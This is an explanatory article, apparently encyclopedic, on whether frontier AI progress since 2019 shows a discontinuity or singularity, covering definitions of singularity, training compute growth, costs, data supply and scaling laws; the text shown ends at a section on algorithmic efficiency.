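# Frontier AI capability trends since 2019 and whether they show a discontinuity or a singularity

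## What would count as a discontinuity or a singularity

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at the time of its release. Since 2019 most frontier models have been large language models, which read and write text in units called tokens, usually a word or part of one. Developers have multiplied the computing power and data that go into these models, and the models' test scores have risen. Some charts of these trends look vertical. People have concluded from such charts that progress has broken with its earlier course (a discontinuity) or that it is heading for a point at which it accelerates out of control (a singularity). Both words have loose and exact meanings, and data can refute only claims that use the exact ones.

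### Frontier models and their training

Training begins with pre-training on text. The model guesses the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct token slightly more probable. After a very large number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any text and has picked up a good deal of knowledge and skill. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers or carries out whole tasks. A scoring procedure rewards good attempts, and further adjustments make the rewarded behaviour more likely. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in both stages. The recipe is still recognisable in 2026. OpenAI credits its work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model.

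| Date | Model | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Wrote several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Over 100 times as many parameters; learned tasks from a few examples in the prompt |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Took images as well as text as input |
| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | First reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering |
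| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Switched between quick answers and longer reasoning |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Improved on a June release in coding and office work |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | First model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity |

According to 9to5Mac, GPT-5's defining feature was automatic switching. The source for the Claude Fable 5.1 entry is Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI rates a model "critical" if it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

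### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth, x(t) = a + bt, adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth, x(t) = a · 2^(t/d), multiplies by the same factor every year, and d is its doubling time. Hyperbolic growth, x(t) = C/(T − t), passes any limit as t approaches a fixed date T, because the denominator shrinks towards zero. In the table, all three curves start at 1, the exponential doubles every year, and the hyperbola has its fixed date at year 10.

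| Year | Linear: 1 + t | Exponential: 2^t | Hyperbolic: 10/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 10.9 | 955 | 100 |
| 9.999 | 11.0 | 1,023 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | infinite |

The hyperbola is far below the exponential for nearly the whole decade, so anyone comparing the two at year 9 would wrongly pick the exponential as the one that becomes infinite. The hyperbola takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and so on. These times add up to exactly ten years, so it becomes infinite at year 10. The exponential takes one year for every doubling, so it never becomes infinite.

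Shrinking doubling times are not enough for a singularity, however. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) gives the curve x(t) = exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential whose values at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, about 5.6, about 595 and about 194 million. It eventually outgrows every ordinary exponential, but it is finite on every date. To reach infinity by a fixed date, a quantity's doubling times must shrink so fast that their sum is finite. This happens when its yearly growth is proportional to its square.

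On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, while hyperbolic growth still curves upward.

Nothing physical follows any of the steeper formulas indefinitely. Sandberg points out that exponential growth needs resources, and that even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light could reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time. Growth under a ceiling often follows a logistic curve, which is close to exponential at first and then flattens. Several researchers found that a hyperbola fitted the history of world population well, but the population has not followed it since 1970. Sandberg thinks such models can still be useful, because a model that predicts infinity may describe the years before it well. The infinity then marks roughly where some factor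 that the model leaves out must take over.

### Jumps and changes of slope

A jump is a sudden rise in level above the earlier trend. A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress, and it can happen with or without a jump. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, and then either leaps ahead once or starts to quadruple every year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
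| Earlier trend | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Jump in year 2 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Steeper slope after year 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 |

After the jump, the quantity stays two years ahead of the old trend. With the steeper slope, its lead grows by one year every year. Both rows show 32 in year 3, so an observer with figures for only years 1 and 3 could not tell which had happened, even though forecasts based on the two cases soon differ greatly.

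A common way to measure jumps comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of 38 technological trends by AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of AI. The study measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a metric had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now at 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate, and one of 100 years or more as large.

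Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity depends heavily on the earlier trend, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* leaves the choice of trend partly to judgement. The researchers normally assumed a linear or an exponential trend, and leaned towards the exponential in doubtful cases. When progress seemed to have entered a faster phase, they started a new trend at the third point, so that one surprising result did not immediately change the trend. They called a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend. They also subtracted the years that had passed from the years of progress a jump represented, so if a metric stalls for a century and then makes up the lost ground in one step, the jump is zero.

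High-temperature superconductors passed the upper threshold. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* reports that the record for that temperature had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year and stood at 35 kelvin in 1986. A year later, a new ceramic raised it to 93 kelvin. At the old rate, that gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years, so the record jumped about 140 years ahead of the trend. The annual increase also grew to 5.7 kelvin, about 14 times what it had been.

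Nuclear weapons made a still larger jump in explosive power by weight, but apparently not in explosive power per dollar, so a claim of a discontinuity has to specify its metric. According to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by weight, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The group estimates that building one more early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with roughly $10,500 for a ton of TNT. These figures are rough, and the bomb's cost covers more than its explosive material.

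A claim of discontinuity also has to specify the curve that progress was expected to follow. AI Impacts found that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships were expected to grow exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 showed eleven moderate jumps when measured against linear or exponential trends, and none when measured against a suitable hyperbola. Discontinuity and singularity are thus close to being rival descriptions of the same data. A hyperbola has no jumps before the date at which it goes to infinity, but someone who expects an exponential may mistake its acceleration for a series of jumps.

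Of the 38 trends, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years, and ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. The group had looked for abrupt cases, so these proportions are closer to an upper bound than to a typical frequency. Two of the cases it studied came from AI, and neither showed a ten-year jump. One was chess programs' ratings between 1984 and 2018. The other was image recognition in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the field's main competition, though the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results for comparison.

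These thresholds are very high for frontier models. GPT-2 itself is less than ten years old. On a trend that doubles annually, a new model would count as a ten-year jump only if it reached 2,048 times the level of a model released one year earlier, which is the one doubling the trend predicts plus ten more. A jump of one or two years could matter a great deal and still fall far below the group's lowest category. This is one reason to report the size of a jump in years as well as whether it passed a threshold.

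A steady trend can also feel abrupt when it crosses a level that people care about. Sandberg describes a version of this argument in which machine intelligence grows in a straight line from a very low start. Observers notice little at first because they can barely distinguish one feeble system from another. When the line passes through the narrow range of human ability, the change seems sudden, even though there has been no jump or change of slope on the underlying scale.

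### Four senses of "singularity"

In his survey Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", many of which overlap. Four are enough to sort most claims about AI trends.

In the strictest sense, the mathematical one, a singularity occurs when a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. David Chalmers illustrates this with a "speed explosion" in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose that designers need two years of work, as they experience it, to double the speed of computer processors, and that human-level AI systems running on those processors take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is the hyperbola again, with T at year 4. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics would stop the process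 before speeds became infinite, though perhaps only at speeds far beyond the human. Exponential growth does not meet this definition, however short its doubling time. A quantity that doubles every month is still finite after ten years, although it has grown by a factor of about 10^36.

The statistician I. J. Good's sense of the term concerns a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though Chalmers dates it to 1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Those activities include designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers regards this as the core meaning of "singularity", whether or not anything becomes infinite. In his version of the argument, there will be AI more intelligent than any human,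 and if so, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument depends on intelligence being comparable across systems, which Chalmers concedes a critic might deny. He also allows that a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could interrupt the sequence.

The second step needs more than a succession of better machines. If the first machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and every later gain is half the one before, the total gain stays below 22% even if the improvements never stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI who defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, uses the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction to state the strong form of the claim, that each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. A growth curve alone can't show whether that condition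 holds, because human engineers with budgets that double every year could produce the same exponential as machines that design their successors. Evidence for Good's singularity therefore has to include evidence about who or what is making the improvements.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described the singularity as a limit to prediction, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to bring it about, and wrote that he would be surprised if that happened before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky explains the strongest version of this view by arguing that one would have to play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. As stated, that goes too far, since a weak player can still predict that Deep Blue will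 win. But a steady exponential is nearly the opposite of Vinge's singularity, because anyone can forecast it from its starting level and doubling time. As long as those forecasts come true, there is no reason to discard the old model. Yudkowsky points out the same conflict, writing that anyone who extends today's curves of computing power smoothly to 2099, through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both Vinge and Good.

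The remaining sense of "singularity" is the loose one, and also the oldest. It means very fast technological change with far-reaching consequences. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. A steep exponential can count as a singularity in this sense, and people often mean no more than that when they talk about a singularity in AI. Vinge quoted the same conversation and thought that von Neumann meant only normal progress. Vinge added that without superhuman intelligence, the outcome would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

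## How fast training compute has grown

Training compute is easier to count than any other input to a frontier model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, predict that models improve as compute grows. If model abilities have broken with their earlier trend, a break in compute growth is one of the first causes to look for.

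### Estimating compute that developers do not publish

Developers often leave training compute out of their papers, so most figures are estimates. Many come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose database covers more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods, and the institute prefers the one that counts operations. For each token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

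training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI lists 3.1 × 10^23. If training uses the same text twice, its tokens count twice. For models that use only part of their network for each token, only the active parameters count.

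The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory or for one another. OpenAI reported that training its image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 trillion operations a second. At 30% utilisation, this comes to 8.1 × 10^21 operations. OpenAI applied both methods to the image-recognition network AlexNet and got 5.0 × 10^17 and 4.7 × 10^17 operations.

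When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the model's training compute from benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to score as well. These estimates can't be used to study how compute affects scores, because they are derived from the scores.

### From GPT-2 to Grok 4

The estimates below come from Epoch AI's list of notable models.

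| Date | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 160 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 (xAI) | 3.5 × 10^26 | 180,000 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^26 | 110,000 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 260,000 |

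The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is weak because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Epoch AI classes it as "speculative", meaning the true value could be about 31 times higher or lower. Taken literally, that range runs from about twice GPT-3's compute to more than Grok 4's. A trend fitted to hundreds of models is much more reliable than any one of these estimates, provided the errors are not all in the same direction.

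GPT-2 is also a misleading starting point. It was an important language model, but its training run was not among the largest of its time. Google's translation system GNMT used more than three times as much compute in 2016. Much of the 160-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was therefore OpenAI catching up with the amount of compute others had already used for different kinds of AI.

Grok 4, from the company now called SpaceXAI, still had the largest known training run in an Epoch AI summary that includes data released in September 2026. This may be partly due to secrecy at other companies, since there is no firm public figure for the flagship models of 2026. New flagships also don't always use more compute than their predecessors. According to the AI newsletter Transformer, each GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations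 to continue the pattern. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run instead used less compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and counting experiments, GPT-5 probably used more compute in total than GPT-4.5.

### The growth rate

In an analysis of models released between 2010 and May 2024, Epoch AI concluded that training compute was growing by a factor of four to five a year. This is a doubling time of five to six months. The analysis covers "notable" models, which have more than 1,000 citations, a record on a well-known benchmark, historical importance or many users. Epoch AI then repeated the calculation for several subsets:

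| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Ten largest at each date | from 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | from 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |
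| OpenAI's largest | from August 2017 | 5× | 3–10 |
| Google DeepMind's largest | from July 2012 | 5× | 4–6 |
| Meta's largest | from July 2015 | 7× | 5–10 |

The figure for all notable language models is unusually high. Epoch AI's explanation is that these models started with far less training compute than the largest AI systems and caught up around the time of GPT-3, and that compute for the largest language models has since grown at about the same rate as for the rest of the frontier.

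The institute also checked whether the rate could have predicted later models. Starting from GPT-3, growth of four times a year gives 1 × 10^25 operations by the date of GPT-4's release, and growth of five times a year gives 3 × 10^25. The estimate for GPT-4 lies between them. But this test was done in hindsight, and someone with only data from before GPT-3 could have justified any growth rate from about three to seven times a year.

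Newer data have barely changed the estimate. A later regression by Epoch AI on 428 notable models gives growth of 4.7 times a year, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts growth since 2020 at five times a year for the five largest language models at each date. On that trend, a record training run finishing in December 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 operations, ten times as many as Grok 4.

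Other measures of growth over the same years give very different results. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of AI as an instrument of national power, uses the median notable model, whose compute grew 48-fold between 2023 and 2024 but only 1.35-fold the following year. The highest compute used by any model on Epoch AI's list followed the opposite pattern. No model from 2024 exceeded Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra of December 2023, and then the record rose tenfold in 2025. The median depends on which smaller models are in the sample, and large language models made up a growing share of it in 2024. Counts of models above a fixed threshold show yet another pattern. Grok 3 was the first known model above 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027, less than two years later, without assuming that growth would speed up.

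### "AI and Compute" and its 3.4-month doubling time

The best-known estimate of the trend was much higher. In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually called "AI and Compute", reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI based the trend on 15 systems that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate how much. It estimated that the largest, AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

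In a reply that July, Carey (2018) argued that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. The rate did not last. If training compute had kept growing tenfold a year after AlphaGo Zero, a run in July 2025 would have used about 15,000 times as much compute as Grok 4.

Larger datasets later gave a doubling time of about six months, mostly because they covered more years. When Epoch AI's researchers fitted 31 models from the period OpenAI had studied, they still found a doubling time of 3.7 months. Extending the data to February 2022, with 93 models, gave 5.7 months. The years after 2017 alone gave 4.5 months, so growth was slower over the whole decade than in either part of it. This can happen because a few very large systems at the end of the first period made its trend line steeper, and the second period started from a lower level.

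Two of those systems were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, and Epoch AI regards them as outliers. Excluding them raises the growth rate of training compute for the ten largest models after 2018 from 3.3 to 4.2 times a year.

Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute differ widely. OpenAI's ratio implies about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, while Epoch AI's current list gives 6.5 × 10^20, about 200 times less. This may be because only one figure includes the simulated games. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI's figure implies growth of about 12 times a year and Epoch AI's about 4.2, the same as Epoch AI's rate for the years since 2018. Two endpoints are a poor way to fit a trend, but the comparison shows how much OpenAI's growth rate could depend on a single program.

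### Chips, running time, cost and power

Developers can raise training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI measured all three for the ten largest models at each date since 2018. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, these account for about 40%, 33% and 27% of the growth. Among the five largest models at each date, more chips accounted for nearer half. Utilisation may also have contributed a little, but only 22 models had usable figures.

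So most of the growth came from developers using more hardware for longer, which is expensive. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. This cost includes energy and a share of the hardware's price, based on how much of its useful life the run used up. On this basis GPT-4 cost $40 million, although buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. Any single estimate could be wrong by a factor of three or four. When the paper adds the cost of staff and experiments for four models, staff make up 29–49% of the total and energy 2–6%.

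Training costs now seem to be rising faster. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, and its November 2026 figure for cost growth is 3.5 times a year. Its other figures imply a similar rate. Training compute grows fivefold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, so costs should grow about 3.4 times a year (5 ÷ 1.49).

The power used for training has grown more slowly than either cost or compute. Training GPT-3 drew about 4.8 megawatts, GPT-4 about 19 and Grok 3 about 110. Epoch AI estimates the growth at 2.1 times a year. Over ten years, chips became about 12 times as energy-efficient. Developers also switched to less precise numbers, which gave another eightfold gain, and made runs about four times as long, which spread the same work over more time. Together, these changes have roughly halved the power needed for a given amount of compute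 each year.

### Jumps and changes of slope since 2019

Epoch AI tested whether the compute data show a discontinuity or a mathematical singularity by fitting four curves: a plain exponential, an exponential with a change of slope, an exponential with a jump, and a hyperbola. It compared them using a score that rewards a close fit but penalises extra parameters, and repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamplings of the data.

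For the ten largest models at each date, a hyperbola never fit the growth in training compute better than a plain exponential did. An exponential with a change in slope always fit better, but the change was a slowdown, most likely around 2018. Compute growth for the largest language models also slowed, around mid-2020. Epoch AI tentatively explains the earlier slowdown by the need for large, purpose-built clusters beyond about 10^22 operations. Until then, researchers could scale up their experiments on readily available chips.

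The evidence on all notable models is less clear. A plain exponential had the best score, but the hyperbola scored best in 24% of the resamplings and a curve with a change of slope did in 42%. Epoch AI therefore does not rule out that growth across the wider field has accelerated.

These tests stop in May 2024, before Grok 3 raised the record from 5.0 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of that increase made up for the previous 14 months, when the record had not changed. GPT-4 and Grok 3 both came about two months earlier than predicted by a line that starts at GPT-3 and grows by a factor of 4.2 a year. Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 4 fall almost exactly on that line. None of the known record runs since GPT-3 was therefore a notable jump when measured in years of growth.

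The clear acceleration in compute began in 2012, well before 2019. OpenAI extended its data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. A surge in the compute used for the largest training runs is therefore not a promising explanation for any acceleration in AI's abilities since 2019. Few training runs from 2026 have public estimates, however, so little can be concluded about that year.

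### Limits to further growth

If training compute kept growing fivefold a year until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Several sources of that growth are running into limits.

The nearest limit on this growth is how long a training run can usefully last. A developer who starts a very long run commits to chips and methods that will be out of date before it ends, and someone who starts later with better ones can finish first with a better model. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. The length of frontier runs has been growing 1.4 times a year and would reach this limit around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). After that, growth in training compute would slow from five times a year to about 3.6 times, unless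 developers added chips faster.

The supply of chips is growing even more slowly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will also fall towards 2.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory.

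For a while, developers can get around this by using a larger share of their chips for their largest run. The largest known data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Training Grok 4 took about 246 million H100-hours, which Colossus 2 could supply in a week. Nine months on the whole site would provide about 40 times as much, enough to stay on the fivefold trend until late 2027. Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. It does not expect any site much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of its posts.

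But a company that used a whole site for one model for nine months would have to give up other uses of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or a little over fourfold a year. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments, and the rest went to final training runs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

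Money sets a later but hard limit on this growth. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. If the cost of the largest run kept rising 3.5 times a year from Grok 4's $490 million, one run would cost $50 billion by early 2029 and about $250 billion by mid-2030. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks the growth in training compute and its cost can continue through 2030. For that to happen, chip sales would have to speed up again, or a single training run would have to use a much larger share of the world's chips. Either way, some company would have to expect a return on a model that costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

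## Growth in training data and algorithmic efficiency

Besides using more compute, developers have trained each generation of models on more text and found ways to get more performance from the same amount of compute. Some publish how much text they used. Nobody can measure improvements in method directly, and researchers' estimates of them differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Training tokens

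| Date | Model | Pre-training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | about 10 billion, used many times over |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 300 billion |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 1.4 trillion |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) | 15 trillion |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 36 trillion |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | more than 32 trillion |

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web text but did not report how many passes it made through the text. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* assumes ten passes, or about 100 billion tokens in all, and says the true figure could be three times higher or lower. On that estimate, GPT-3 may have processed only about three times as many tokens as GPT-2, although it had about 30 times as much text.

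The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the average growth of training datasets at 2.5 times a year. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the growth for language models at 3.7 times a year since 2010. From GPT-3 to Llama 3, the growth was about 2.7 times a year.

Growth in training data seems to have slowed since then. DeepSeek used only about twice as many tokens for V4 as Meta had used for Llama 3 two years earlier. Meta reported about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout in 2025, but that total included images. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish figures for their flagship models, so the largest datasets may be bigger than any of these. The counts are also not quite comparable, because each developer splits text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, which would be more than 15 trillion if counted with the tokenizers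 of the models the paper compares it with.

### Scaling laws

Developers use scaling laws to help decide how much data to train on. These laws relate a model's size and training data to its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

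Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that the loss falls as a power law, so every tenfold increase in an input multiplies the loss by the same factor. For compute, the loss was proportional to C^−0.05, so a tenfold increase lowered it by about 11%. They also concluded that developers should spend most extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens.

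Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the penalties for having too small a model and too little data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

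DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. It was short of data: by the formula, its penalty for size was 0.05 and its penalty for data was 0.25. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train a quarter of the parameters on more than four times the tokens. Its penalties were 0.08 and 0.16, which lowered the predicted loss from 1.99 to 1.94, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. Hoffmann's team concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. If compute grows fivefold a year, tokens should then grow by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five), which is close to the observed rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports that later researchers traced Kaplan's different answer to the small size of his team's models and to flaws in how the team counted parameters and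 set up training.

The formula also gives the return on further compute. The table starts from Chinchilla and divides each tenfold increase equally between parameters and tokens:

| Compute | Predicted loss | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.937 | |
| 10 times | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 100 times | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 times | 1.778 | 0.036 |

The loss above E falls by about 29% from each row to the next, so each reduction is smaller than the last. A thousandfold increase raises the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token from 14% to 17%, and that probability could reach at most 18%.

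These numbers depend on the text and on how it is split into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues used different data and found a flatter curve, on which ten times the compute removes 19% of the reducible loss. Halving that loss takes about 90 times as much compute on DeepMind's curve and about 1,700 times as much on theirs. If compute grows fivefold a year, the reducible loss would fall by 14–22% a year, depending on the curve.

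Exponential growth in inputs thus reduces loss at a steady percentage rate, so each absolute reduction is smaller than the last. The formula produces no jump or singularity while the inputs grow smoothly. But users do not care about loss as such. It is an average over all kinds of text, and a small fall in the average can hide a large gain in a skill that affects only a few tokens, such as getting the last line of a calculation right.

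### The supply of human text

If data has to grow along with compute, developers will eventually need more text than people have written. *Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, forecasts when this would happen. They estimated that the indexed web holds an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens (90% interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), after adjusting for quality and repeated use. They projected demand both from the past growth of datasets and from the amount of data that the expected growth in compute would require. In their median projection, demand reaches the whole stock in 2028 (80% interval 2026 to 2032). The paper's 2022 version had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. The team became more optimistic when other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as curated sources and that models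 can learn from repeated text.

The date comes sooner if developers overtrain their models, which means training them on more tokens than is optimal under the scaling law for a model of that size. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on all 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Overtraining wastes training compute, but it produces a small model that takes little compute to run.

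DeepSeek-V4's dataset is about a tenth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens. If datasets grew from that size by a factor of 2.5 a year, they would reach the size of the stock in late 2028. At the slower rate between Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4, a factor of about 1.5 a year, they would reach it in early 2032. Both dates are within the forecast's range, although some of DeepSeek's tokens may not be human text.

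Meanwhile, developers have found ways to depend less on new human text, such as training on the same text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same data were almost as good as new data, and that the benefit of further passes declined towards zero. Repetition can therefore extend the supply of data only by a small factor, which cannot sustain exponential growth for long.

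Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Motif 3's training data includes synthetic question-and-answer pairs as well as web pages, code and mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, training data has shifted from barely filtered web text to heavily processed and often synthetic material aimed at the tasks developers want models to do well.

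Reinforcement learning changes the problem more deeply, because developers need tasks that can be scored reliably but don't need a human-written solution to each one. It suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers, but is harder to apply to work whose quality only a person can judge. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on data, including environments for reinforcement learning.

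### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

If an old training method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new one needs only C/f, the new method's efficiency gain is f. A model's "effective compute" is its actual training compute multiplied by this gain, which is the amount the old method would have needed to match the model's performance. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year.

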